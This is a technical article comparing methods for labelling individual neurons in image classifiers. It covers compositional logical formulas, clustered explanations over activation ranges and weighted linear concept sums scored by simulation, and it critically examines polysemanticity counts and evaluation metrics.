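A person therefore had to decide, and others could disagree. Unit 4's formula of length three is "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom", and the verdict is "polysemantic: columns/chandeliers". Another person might call columns and chandeliers parts of a single concept, the grand interior. Mu and Andreas don't report a second set of ratings, so we can't tell how often two people would agree. The verdicts are also incomplete as labels. Eight of the 13 polysemantic units in the appendix have summaries that end in "other" or "others", such as "rocks/forests/other", so the researchers didn't name everything these units respond to, even after inspecting the images.

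The 31 percent is best read as a rough estimate for one layer of one network, a ResNet-18 examined in 2020. It could easily be too low, because the masks leave out concepts that activate a unit more weakly. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) tries to replace personal judgement with a measurement. Part of its index uses CLIP to measure how distinct the groups of a unit's responses are, which is repeatable but still depends on how CLIP represents similarity. CLIP might well place a cradle and a fire escape far apart, as a comparison of the words would.

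### IoU and the network's accuracy

If formulas describe something that matters in the network, they should help predict its behaviour. Mu and Andreas first tested this using the network's accuracy. For each unit, they measured how often the network correctly classified the images that activated the unit, then compared this accuracy with the IoU of the unit's formula.

The network tends to be more accurate when units with higher-scoring formulas are active (correlation 0.31). The correlation became stronger as the maximum formula length increased. With 512 units, a correlation of this size is very unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units.

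The result also has a plausible explanation that doesn't require the well-described units to do anything special. Bathrooms contain sinks and toilets that annotators outline reliably, which helps a bathroom unit get a high IoU. Bathrooms may also be easy to recognise, which would raise the network's accuracy on the same images. Mu and Andreas find the result unsurprising because people chose the annotated concepts for their relevance to scenes.

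They repeated the analysis on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the correlation reversed, to −0.60. The concepts in this case were individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. A unit that these simple features describe well probably relies on a shortcut, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. A high IoU can therefore indicate either a useful response or a shortcut, depending on the concepts available.

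A conference reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper noted that a weak link with accuracy could mean either that individual units matter little to the network's decisions or that the explanations are poor. A correlation can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### The copy-paste tests

The second test changes an image and checks whether the network's answer changes as the formula predicts. This is possible because the labelled layer comes just before the final classification, so each unit has a *connection weight* to every scene class. A large positive weight means that activating the unit raises that class's score.

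Mu and Andreas chose a scene class, found the units with the largest weights to it, and read their formulas. Most of the formulas made sense for the class. For example, units for houses and staircases contribute to "fire escape". They then looked for a concept that shouldn't matter to the class and added it to a photograph. Another unit that contributes to "fire escape" has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", so they pasted a cradle into a picture of a street.

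They showed the edited images to the ResNet-18 and to three other networks trained on the same scenes, including DenseNet-161, another convolutional classifier. All four networks had given the same answer for each original image.

| Original answer | Edit | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swimming hole | water turned blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
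| corridor | igloo added | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| street | cradle added | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| forest path | laundry machines added | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |

In the ResNet-18, all four edits had the intended effect. The laundry example is the most useful for judging multi-concept labels. One of the units that contribute to "viaduct" has the formula "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct", and we can't explain why the edit works unless the label includes both viaducts and washing machines.

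The other networks' answers complicate the interpretation, because in 5 of the 12 cases they match the ResNet-18's new answer even though these networks don't contain the units that the formulas describe. Mu and Andreas suggest that the blue-water result reflects a bias in the training photographs, which all four networks learned. If so, the formula identified a real regularity that isn't specific to unit 483. Some of the other answers need no special explanation, since "igloo" is a sensible answer for a picture that now contains an igloo, and "laundromat" for one with laundry machines.

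The change from "corridor" to "clean room" is the best evidence for a particular unit's formula. It occurred only in the ResNet-18, where a unit with the formula "martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain" contributes to "clean room". Few people would have predicted "clean room" from the edited picture alone. The change was also fairly reliable when Mu and Andreas varied the igloo's size and position, whereas the cradle worked less consistently. Pasted objects that were too small generally didn't change the model's answer.

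However, these are four chosen examples, and the paper doesn't give a success rate. Another reviewer called them "tantalizing" and objected to the lack of large-scale measurements. The paper also lacks two simple controls. One would be to paste in objects that the formula doesn't mention and measure how often they change the answer. The other would be to ablate the unit and repeat the edit. If the model still classified the corridor with the igloo as "clean room", the unit named in the explanation would not be responsible for the change.

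## A separate formula for each range of activation

Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations. ResNet-50 unit 136 responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, so even a ten-concept formula would probably leave out dogs. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a unit's activations into five ranges and search for a separate formula in each.

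La Rosa and colleagues first checked whether the labels depend on the cut-off. For 100 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, they widened the range in steps from the top 0.5 percent of activations to the top 50 percent. Colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. Colours and objects have similar average areas, so the authors do not attribute this shift to larger masks favouring larger concepts. They conclude that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. However, the search also tends to return colours when activations are random, so the shift may only mean that weak activations carry little information.

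### How the method divides the activations

The main experiments use the last convolutional layer of the same ResNet-18, with ADE20k as the probing dataset. The procedure for one unit is as follows.

1. Record the unit's activations on the whole dataset and discard the zeros.
2. Sort the remaining values into five groups with *k-means*. This algorithm places five centres, assigns each value to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Activations are single numbers, so the result is five neighbouring intervals.
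3. For each interval, mark the pixels whose activation lies inside it.
4. Use beam search to find the three-concept formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the marked pixels.

This procedure is the same as Mu and Andreas's method when it uses a single range that covers the top 0.5 percent of activations.

La Rosa and colleagues chose k-means over equal percentiles to keep activations with the same meaning together. A percentile boundary can split a unit's responses to cars between two ranges, and the search may then miss cars in both. K-means can split them too, because it groups activations by their numerical values alone. It also returns five ranges for every unit, even one that responds to a single thing.

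Increasing the number of ranges lowered the average IoU from 0.15 to 0.09 with 10 ranges and to 0.07 with 15, and fewer than about 30 percent of the labels were new. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, La Rosa (2024) adds that 75 percent of the labels recurred in adjacent ranges when there were many ranges. The concept therefore doesn't necessarily change from one range to the next.

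### How the search skips most formulas

One search already took about an hour per unit, so five would take about five hours. La Rosa and colleagues reduced the time by calculating an upper limit on each formula's IoU before computing the actual value. Computing the actual value requires comparing masks pixel by pixel over the whole dataset.

Suppose that a range contains 1,000 pixels, 200 of them on streets and 100 on cars. "Street OR car" can cover at most 300 of them. Streets occupy 2,000 pixels in total and cars 500. If the rectangles drawn around the two overlap by no more than 400 pixels, the formula's mask must cover at least 2,100. The IoU can't exceed

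$$\frac{300}{1000 + 2100 - 300} \approx 0.11$$

If the search has already found a formula that scores 0.12, it can discard "street OR car" without comparing any masks. The full calculation works image by image and adds up the results. For AND, it also uses the largest rectangle that fits inside each concept's outline, which gives a lower bound on how much two concepts overlap.

On 100 units, the ordinary beam search computed the real IoU of an average of 39,656 formulas per unit. Limits based only on the sizes of the concepts reduced this to 23,602. Adding the rectangles and each concept's overlap with the active pixels reduced it to 129, and the time per unit fell to under two minutes.

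The limit is never below a formula's real IoU, so the search never discards a formula that would have scored highest. It therefore does as well as the full beam search, but no better. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* later found that, when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 percent of beam-search formulas were not the best available.

### What the scores measure in each range

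IoU usually rises as formulas get longer, so La Rosa and colleagues report five other measures alongside it.

| Measure | What it measures for a label and a range |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Share of the label's pixels whose activation is in the range |
| Activation coverage | Share of the range's pixels that the label covers |
| Sample coverage | Share of the images containing the label in which the two overlap |
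| Explanation coverage | Share of the images with activations in the range in which the two overlap |
| Label masking | Similarity of the unit's activations in the range before and after hiding everything except the label's region |

Detection accuracy and activation coverage are precision and recall, calculated on pixels. Together they determine the IoU:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

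The two measures that count images are much easier to satisfy, because a single shared pixel is enough. The averages for the ResNet-18 were as follows.

| Activations | IoU | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage | Label masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
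| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Top 0.5 percent only | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The labels for the weakest activations have the highest IoU, 0.27, but this may reflect little more than the size of the two regions being compared. Most of these labels are combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which cover part of almost every picture, and large masks overlap a good deal even when they are unrelated. For example, if one random mask covers 54 percent of all pixels and another covers 34 percent, their expected IoU is about 0.26.

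The average IoU over the five ranges is 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 for the top 0.5 percent. But La Rosa and colleagues point out that the two lowest ranges raise this average, and without them it is about 0.10. The improvement in the highest range is small but more meaningful. This range is wider than the top 0.5 percent, and its labels cover more of the activations (0.22 compared with 0.15) with no loss in the other scores.

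Even in the highest range, the label poorly predicts how strongly the unit will respond. In nearly half of the images that contain the labelled concept, the unit's activation on it never reaches that range, and only 18 percent of the concept's pixels have activations in the range. The formula for a range describes what is common there, which doesn't mean that the concept always produces activations that strong.

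### Unit 455 and unit 368

Unit 455 responds to streets in all its activation ranges, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues call this pattern *progressive specialization*. They observed it in layers that end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In these layers, lower activations correspond to general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones to more particular objects.

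The pattern also appears within single pictures, where lower activations often surround the object that produces the highest ones. Part of this may be an artefact of resizing, because the method has to stretch the network's coarse grid of activations to the size of the annotations. If it blends neighbouring values, as Network Dissection does, every strong response gets a border of intermediate values. A unit that detected only cars would then have a ring of weaker activations around each car, and the search might label that ring "road".

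Unit 368 is labeled with windmill, closet and amusement park in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues present it as an example of polysemanticity. A windmill's sails look a bit like the spokes of a Ferris wheel, so windmills and amusement parks may share a shape, but closets don't obviously fit. A formula for the top 0.5 percent of activations alone would have missed the concepts that occur only in lower ranges.

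A narrow label would be less misleading for unit 455. If a tool named only the most specific kind of street, a reader could still guess that the unit responds to other streets, whereas a reader who saw only "windmill" would not guess that a unit also responds to closets.

### Why the count rises to 85 percent

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged about 85 percent of them polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent, but they judged only one formula per unit. La Rosa and colleagues judged the labels for all five activation ranges and counted a unit as non-polysemantic only if all its labels were related.

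More labels give a unit more chances to fail. Suppose that each range has a 31 percent chance of containing unrelated concepts, independently of the others. The share of units with at least one such range is then

$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 0.84$$

The real ranges aren't independent, and the formulas here have three concepts instead of ten, so the close match with 85 percent is partly luck. But the calculation shows that the count could rise this far even if no range were more mixed than the highest one.

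Default labels also complicate the count. La Rosa and colleagues found them in the lowest range of 93 percent of units and in the second-lowest range of 37 percent. A default label such as "Black OR blue OR grey" has no particular connection to streets or windmills, so counting these labels would classify nearly every unit as polysemantic. La Rosa's thesis states that the count excludes them, which is sensible.

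However, the thesis also defines polysemanticity differently. It calls a unit polysemantic if the label of at least one range mixes unrelated concepts, but not if the ranges merely have different labels. A unit labelled only with windmills in one range and only with closets in another would be polysemantic under the 2023 paper's definition but not under the thesis's. Both texts report that about 15 percent of units are not polysemantic, so it's unclear which definition the inspection followed.

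The 2023 paper calls the evaluation subjective and the numbers an indication. The researchers made the judgements themselves, with the same difficulty as in the earlier ones. Labels with unrelated words can share a visual idea that the dataset has no name for, which would make 85 percent too high. The count is reasonable evidence that a label for the strongest activations rarely describes a unit completely, but weaker evidence that most units have several separate functions.

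### Fifteen concepts per unit

Oikarinen and Weng object that the method produces 15 concepts per unit "that interact in complicated ways". Readers have to interpret five formulas, each with its own ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and remember which range of activation each one describes. This is a serious drawback for a tool meant to save people from inspecting units by eye.

The reason to accept it is that the network uses the weaker activations too. La Rosa and colleagues set the activations in one range at a time to zero and counted how many of the network's predictions changed. Zeroing the highest range changed 13.8 percent of predictions, zeroing any of the middle three changed between 11.6 and 12.9 percent, and zeroing the lowest changed 9.7 percent. Zeroing only the top 0.5 percent of activations changed 12.9 percent. The lower ranges probably contain many more positions than the top 0.5 percent,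 so a typical weak activation matters much less than a strong one, but weak activations still matter together. This agrees with the Top Impact results for ResNet-50.

This experiment supports describing all the ranges, but it doesn't show that the formulas describe them well. The lowest range almost always has a default label, yet removing its activations changes nearly one prediction in ten. A default label such as "black OR blue OR grey" is unlikely to explain what those activations contribute.

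A tool could also make the descriptions much shorter by leaving out the default labels and merging neighbouring ranges whose formulas mean nearly the same thing. Unit 455 would then need only a short phrase about streets and a note that specific settings activate it more. Unit 368 would still need a list of three items, but that is readable. Oikarinen and Weng agree that a description should cover the whole range of activations, and they try to do this with fewer concepts by giving each one a weight.

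### Several functions or one graded function

A unit with different labels in different ranges may still have only one function. A unit that measured how closely something resembled an eagle might respond strongly to eagles, less to hawks and weakly to sparrows. The method could give it three labels, but "birds, especially eagles" would be a better description.

Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of individual ResNet-50 units into eight equal intervals and plotted which image classes appeared in each. Unit 140 responds to different types of birds at different strengths, and they describe it as mostly monosemantic. They describe unit 136, which responds to snow and dogs, as having two distinct roles. That description should be checked, because sled dogs appear in snow and the unit may be responding only to the snow. If dogs on grass or indoors activate the unit as much as dogs in snow,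 then responding to dogs is a separate role.

A graded description should predict the order of responses to new images. For unit 455, one could rank new street photographs by how closely they match the specific settings and compare that ranking with the activations. For unit 368, it's hard to say which images should rank between a closet and a windmill, so a list is the better description until someone finds a common property.

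The test works better if it starts from the concept instead of the range. La Rosa and colleagues look for concepts that are common in a chosen range, whereas *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a chosen concept activates a unit. The paper studies language models, using texts sorted into categories such as business and sports. For the units most active on a category, the activations for different categories formed roughly bell-shaped distributions with different averages and limited overlap. The distributions overlapped more for less active units.

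They then gave each category a range, its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, and set only the activations inside that range to zero. In GPT-2, on a dataset with 14 categories, removing whole units lowered accuracy on the other categories by 15.4 percentage points, while removing only the range lowered it by 1.5. Accuracy on the target category fell by about 80 points either way. In Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model, the ranges separated the categories much less well. On news topics, accuracy on the other categories fell by 66.0 points with whole units removed and by 48.4 with only the range removed.

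The similar loss on the target category is expected, since its range contains nearly all of its activations. The loss on the other categories is more informative because it depends on how often their activations fall in the same range. By this measure, the ranges are fairly separate in GPT-2 and overlap heavily in Llama. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also describes overlap in language models, where a unit's groups of related words are spread across several levels of activation and mix less at the higher levels. These findings don't establish how image models behave, but they are a reason not to assume that each concept has its own range.

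In the layer that La Rosa and colleagues studied, the network averages each unit's activations over the picture and multiplies the result by the unit's connection weights. A unit may therefore respond to several unrelated things, but its effect on the class scores varies only in size. If a closet activates unit 368 half as strongly as a windmill over the same area, it changes each class score in the same direction, but by half as much. In earlier layers, activations in different ranges can have different effects, because later units can respond to a strong input but not to a weak one.

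## Labels as weighted sums of concepts

The *linear explanations* of Oikarinen and Weng are short weighted sums, such as 2 × snow + 1 × dog. In this example, snow activates the unit about twice as strongly as a dog does. La Rosa and colleagues would need a separate formula for each activation range to express this. A weighted sum also predicts an activation for any image, so anyone can measure its accuracy.

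### A probability for every concept and image

The method starts with a matrix $P$ that has one row per concept and one column per probing image. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that concept $i$ appears in image $j$. There are two ways to fill in $P$.

The label version uses existing annotations, so every entry is 0 or 1. For ImageNet, the concepts are the 1,000 class names and the broader categories above them in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A picture of a lemur counts as both "lemur" and "mammal".

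The other version gets its probabilities from SigLIP, a model that resembles CLIP but treats each pairing of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question. In CLIP-Dissect, "snow" and "dog" compete for probability, whereas SigLIP can give both a high probability for the same picture. The entries are

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(a\, t_i \cdot v_j + ab)$$

where $t_i$ is SigLIP's vector for the concept, $v_j$ is its vector for the image, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants $a$ and $b$ so that the probabilities agree as closely as possible with ImageNet's labels. Their vocabulary of 8,438 concepts combines class names, Broden labels and common English nouns.

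### Fitting and selecting the concepts

The activation to predict, $q_j$, is a single number per image. For a convolutional unit, it is the unit's activation averaged over all positions. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70 percent of the probing images, use 10 percent to decide which concepts to keep, and test on the remaining 20 percent. With ImageNet's validation set, that gives 35,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images.

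The first step is a sparse regression, which finds the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \Bigl(q_j - \sum_i w_i P_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\Bigl(0.99\sum_i |w_i| + 0.005\sum_i w_i^2\Bigr)$$

The first part is the squared error of the predictions, and the second penalises large weights, with $\lambda$ controlling the strength of the penalty. Penalising absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding concepts from the sum. The regression alone didn't reliably reduce the sum to about five concepts per unit, so a greedy search builds the final list one concept at a time.

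1. Take the 10 unused concepts with the highest weights in the regression.
2. For each one, fit a small regression that contains it and the concepts already on the list. Measure the correlation between the predicted and real activations on the validation images.
3. Discard the candidates that raise the correlation by less than 0.02, and add the best of the others to the list.
4. Repeat until no candidate passes or the list has 10 concepts.

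A final regression without the penalty sets the weights of the selected concepts. The search ranks candidates from the highest weight down, so it is unlikely to try a concept that lowers the activation. Linear explanations therefore have no practical equivalent of the "AND NOT blue" in the formula for unit 483.

The greedy search adds little accuracy. Keeping the five concepts with the highest weights gave almost the same average score in the SigLIP version and a slightly better one in the label version. Oikarinen and Weng prefer the search because it can give simple units shorter explanations.

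Linear explanations are much faster to produce than logical formulas. In their crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues produced linear explanations for all 2,048 units in the last block of ResNet-50 in about an hour. Three-concept formulas took about 92 hours, and formulas for five activation ranges took about 275.

### One prediction by hand

One unit in ResNet-50 responds to lobsters and clarinets, among other things. Its SigLIP explanation is

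$$4.02 \times \text{seafood} + 3.81 \times \text{crustacean} + 3.47 \times \text{wind instrument} + 0.44$$

The constant 0.44 is the prediction for an image that contains none of the three concepts. Suppose that SigLIP gives a photograph of a lobster a probability of 0.5 for "seafood", 0.6 for "crustacean" and 0 for "wind instrument". The predicted activation is

$$4.02 \times 0.5 + 3.81 \times 0.6 + 3.47 \times 0 + 0.44 \approx 4.7$$

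A photograph of a clarinet with a probability of 0.8 for "wind instrument" and 0 for the others gets about 3.2.

The label version for the same unit is 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. Each label is 0 or 1 for a given image, so the formula predicts 2.92 for every lobster or crab, 1.77 for every wind instrument and 0.47 for everything else. If no image has both labels, a least-squares fit makes these numbers the average activations of the three groups. This makes the label version easy to interpret, but it can't predict which lobsters activate the unit most. The unit's highest activations are above 6.

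The weights in the two versions aren't comparable. Oikarinen and Weng note that the SigLIP weights are often larger, probably because the two matrices differ. A weight may be large only because SigLIP rarely assigns its concept a high probability.

### Testing a label by simulation

*Simulation* means predicting a unit's activations on new images from its label alone, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the test for language models in 2023, using GPT-4 both to write the labels and to predict the activations. For image models, Oikarinen and Weng used a larger SigLIP model as the *simulator*. It estimates how likely each concept in the label is to appear in an image, and the predicted activation is the sum of these estimates, each multiplied by its concept's weight. A one-word label is treated as a sum with a single concept of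 weight 1.

The simulator was meant to be a different model from the explainer, which chooses the concepts. Otherwise, both could misinterpret a word in the same way, and the label would score well even though a person reading it would predict something else.

*Correlation scoring* computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations on the 10,000 test images. Multiplying all the predictions by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. Oikarinen and colleagues later tested 18 evaluation measures. Correlation was one of the few that reliably dropped when someone deleted half of a correct concept's labels or added wrong ones.

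*Ablation scoring* measures whether the predictions are good enough for the network to use. It replaces the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and records how much the network's loss changes on each image:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the normal loss on image $x$, $L_{\text{predicted}}(x)$ is the loss with the predicted activation, and $L_{\text{mean}}(x)$ is the loss when the unit always outputs its average activation. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a label no more useful than the average scores 0. This score requires predictions on the right scale, so Oikarinen and Weng first fit a multiplier and a constant on the validation images.

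### How well the sums predict activations

Linear explanations had the highest average correlations in all five networks. The table also gives the average number of concepts per explanation.

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect | Linear (labels) | Linear (SigLIP) | Concepts (labels) | Concepts (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.37 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.70 | 4.25 |
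| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 7.60 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.53 | 1.51 |

The two ViT networks are *vision transformers*, which divide a picture into patches and pass information between them. All the scores are for units in the second-to-last layer.

The improvement over CLIP-Dissect is large, but with a correlation of 0.38, the explanations still account for only about 14 percent of the variation in a unit's activations.

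The ablation scores for ResNet-50 are 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.04 for the label version and 0.07 for the SigLIP version. They are much lower than the correlations, mostly because they measure the same fit on a harsher scale. With a correlation of $\rho$, the best-scaled predictions have errors $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as large as those from always predicting the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about $1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This formula gives 0.07 for a correlation of 0.38 and 0.04 for 0.29, which match the measured averages. Under the same assumption, an ablation score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87.

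Oikarinen and Weng offer three possible explanations for the low scores: the units may not be interpretable, the linear explanations may not be good enough, or the simulator may be too weak. They believe the units themselves account for a large part of the problem. Their results for ViT-B/16 support this, since some of its units reach correlations above 0.9 with the same method and simulator. The tools therefore work well when a unit has a clear meaning.

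The results still depend on the tools. Replacing the SigLIP explainer with an older CLIP model lowered the average for ResNet-50 from 0.38 to 0.32, and restricting the vocabulary to ImageNet's class names lowered it to 0.34. These tests used only weaker alternatives, so they don't show how much a better explainer could raise the average. The simulator also has trouble with technical names. For example, the label version sometimes uses "leporid", a category that includes rabbits, and SigLIP may not match that word to images of rabbits. Scoring the label version with ImageNet's own annotations instead of SigLIP's estimates would show how much of the error comes from the simulator.

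### When the simulator resembles the explainer

The explainer and the simulator are different models, but both belong to the SigLIP family, so they may share a visual representation of "seafood" that differs from people's. Oikarinen and Weng checked for this by replacing the simulator with a CLIP model.

| ResNet-50 | SigLIP simulator | CLIP simulator |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.17 |
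| Linear (labels) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear (SigLIP) | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The SigLIP version's score fell the most but was still the highest. Its lead over the label version fell by half, from about 0.08 to 0.04, and in ResNet-18 it fell by two-thirds. Much of that lead therefore probably comes from the related simulator. The lead over CLIP-Dissect is more secure, especially since a CLIP simulator may well give higher scores to labels from another CLIP model.

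The test with a CLIP explainer and a SigLIP simulator also used models from different families. It still scored 0.32, slightly above the label version's 0.29, which suggests that a larger vocabulary helps even when the simulator is unrelated to the explainer.

### Snow, dogs and birds

Units 136 and 140 in ResNet-50 show two reasons why a unit's label might need several concepts. Unit 136 responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs, while unit 140 responds to different kinds of bird.

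The label version's explanation of unit 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. All three concepts relate to travelling over snow, so counting each as a separate meaning would give three where there is only one. The unit also responds to dogs, a second role that Oikarinen and Weng report their method captures.

The regression can partly test whether the unit responds to dogs or only to the snow around sled dogs. ImageNet gives each photograph a single main class, so a picture of a dog sled counts as a sled, not a dog. A weight for dogs must therefore come mostly from pictures whose main subject is a dog. But ImageNet has no class for snow, so the label version can't distinguish a husky on snow from a husky on grass.

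The terms in a sum can also describe a graded response rather than separate meanings. One unit has the explanation 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44. Lemurs are mammals, so a lemur gets 2.92, while any other mammal gets 0.80. The two animal terms together describe one meaning, mammals, with a stronger response to lemurs. Beverages appear to be a second meaning. Unit 140 could be described the same way, with a general term for birds and extra weight for particular kinds.

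Terms that look unrelated can share a visual feature, as in some logical formulas. A randomly chosen unit in ResNet-50 has the SigLIP explanation 5.03 × ocarina + 2.77 × birdhouse + 2.28 × rodent + 1.98 × harmonica + 0.52. An ocarina is a small wind instrument with finger holes, and a birdhouse has a round entrance. MILAN's caption for the unit is "Animals and things with black dots". If the unit detects small dark circles, all four terms reflect that one shape, and MILAN's caption is more accurate than the weighted sum. A simple test would be to show the unit pictures of bowling balls or electrical sockets, which also have small dark holes.

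Another unit's SigLIP explanation contains the terms "fluorescent", "diving", "aquarium", "darkness" and "digital clock". These probably describe things that glow against a dark background. The label version lists coral reefs, digital clocks and fish but has no word for glowing or darkness, so it makes the unit look more polysemantic.

### Why transformer units get short explanations

Explanations for the vision transformers have fewer than two concepts on average, compared with more than four for the ResNets. Oikarinen and Weng think many of the transformer units are either very clear or very hard to explain. A clear unit needs only one concept, as with unit 1541 of ViT-B/16, and for an unexplained unit, no concept improves the prediction enough to pass the 0.02 threshold. The shorter explanations therefore don't necessarily mean that transformer units are less polysemantic.

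Some transformer units, about 5 percent in ViT-B/16 and 7 percent in ViT-L/32, are also *dead*, meaning that they hardly activate on any image. An explanation's length is therefore uninformative without its score.

VGG-16 has the longest explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng interpret as a sign that its units are polysemantic. The search threshold suggests another reason. If two concepts are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the activation add up. Raising an explanation's correlation from 0.35 to 0.37 therefore requires a concept whose own correlation is at least

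$$\sqrt{0.37^2 - 0.35^2} = 0.12$$

For a yes-or-no concept that appears in a share $p$ of the images, the correlation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $d$ is the difference between the unit's average activation with and without the concept, measured in standard deviations. A common concept therefore needs a much smaller $d$ than a rare one to reach a correlation of 0.12.

| Concept | Share of images | Difference needed |
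|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 0.1% | 3.8 standard deviations |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 1.2 standard deviations |
| All dogs in ImageNet | about 12% | 0.4 standard deviations |

Of the five networks, only VGG-16 was tested on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A single class passes the threshold much more easily there than in ImageNet, so VGG-16's explanations could be longer even if its units were no more polysemantic.

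The same calculation shows that a linear explanation is likely to miss a second concept if it is rare and the neuron responds to it weakly. Dogs are so common in ImageNet that even a fairly weak response to them can enter the sum. If unit 136 responded equally weakly to a single kind of lizard, the search would probably leave that lizard out. Using every activation solves the problem of looking only at the top images, but it favors common concepts.

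### Concepts that appear together

Correlated concepts make individual weights hard to interpret. If "seafood" and "crustacean" had the same probability in every image, the regression could divide the weight between them in any way without changing its predictions. Real concepts are rarely so closely linked, but the weights in the lobster unit's explanation, 4.02 for "seafood" and 3.81 for "crustacean", still don't show that seafood matters more.

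The 0.02 threshold removes many near-duplicates, because a concept that repeats information already in the sum hardly improves the correlation. This keeps explanations short, but an explanation can also replace a real cause with something that usually accompanies it. If a unit detects snow and the vocabulary contains only "ski" and "snowmobile", those concepts will receive the weight. The predicted activation for a photograph of skis in a shop would then be high, even though the unit might not respond.

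The usual remedy is to test the unit on images in which the concepts appear separately. For the lobster unit, these would include prawns in the sea, which are crustaceans but not food, and cooked fish, which is seafood but not a crustacean. Random test images contain the same correlations as the training images, so a high simulation score can't replace this check.

### What averaging over the picture hides

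Oikarinen and Weng average each unit's activations over the whole image. In the last block of ResNet-50, a unit normally outputs 49 values, one for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid. A unit with an activation of 9.8 in five cells and 0 elsewhere has an average of 1, as does a unit with an activation of 1 in every cell. A strong response to a small object can therefore have the same average as a weak response to the background.

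Unit 136's lower activations for dogs could therefore mean that dogs activate it weakly, or that they activate it strongly but fill less of the picture than snow does. La Rosa and colleagues divided the activations at individual positions, so a "low" activation in their work isn't the same as a low average here.

In this layer, averaging the activations loses nothing that affects the network's output, because the network's next step averages them too. In earlier layers, averaging loses information that later units use, and scores are lower. In ResNet-50's first block, the average correlation is 0.23 for the SigLIP version and 0.10 for the label version. Oikarinen and Weng attribute part of the drop to the simulator, which can't predict activations at individual positions, and part to units that are harder to describe. They suggest filling the matrix position by position, using outlined concepts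 or a segmentation model, though this would take more computation.

### Several concepts or better ones

Oikarinen and colleagues limited linear explanations to one concept, which helped separate the benefit of naming several concepts from the benefit of using all the activations. They also used simulation to compare linear explanations with the logical formulas. The SigLIP correlation scores for the two networks are below.

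| Method | Concepts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Linear (labels) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Linear (SigLIP) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Compositional explanation | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Formulas for five ranges | 15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Linear (labels) | Variable | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Linear (SigLIP) | Variable | 0.38 | 0.35 |

INVERT, a method from 2023, builds logical formulas from a dataset's class labels. In ResNet-50, allowing more than one concept raised the SigLIP version's score from 0.24 to 0.38, and this gain accounts for most of its lead over CLIP-Dissect. In ViT-B/16, the SigLIP version had most of its lead with just one concept, which is consistent with the short explanations that transformer units receive.

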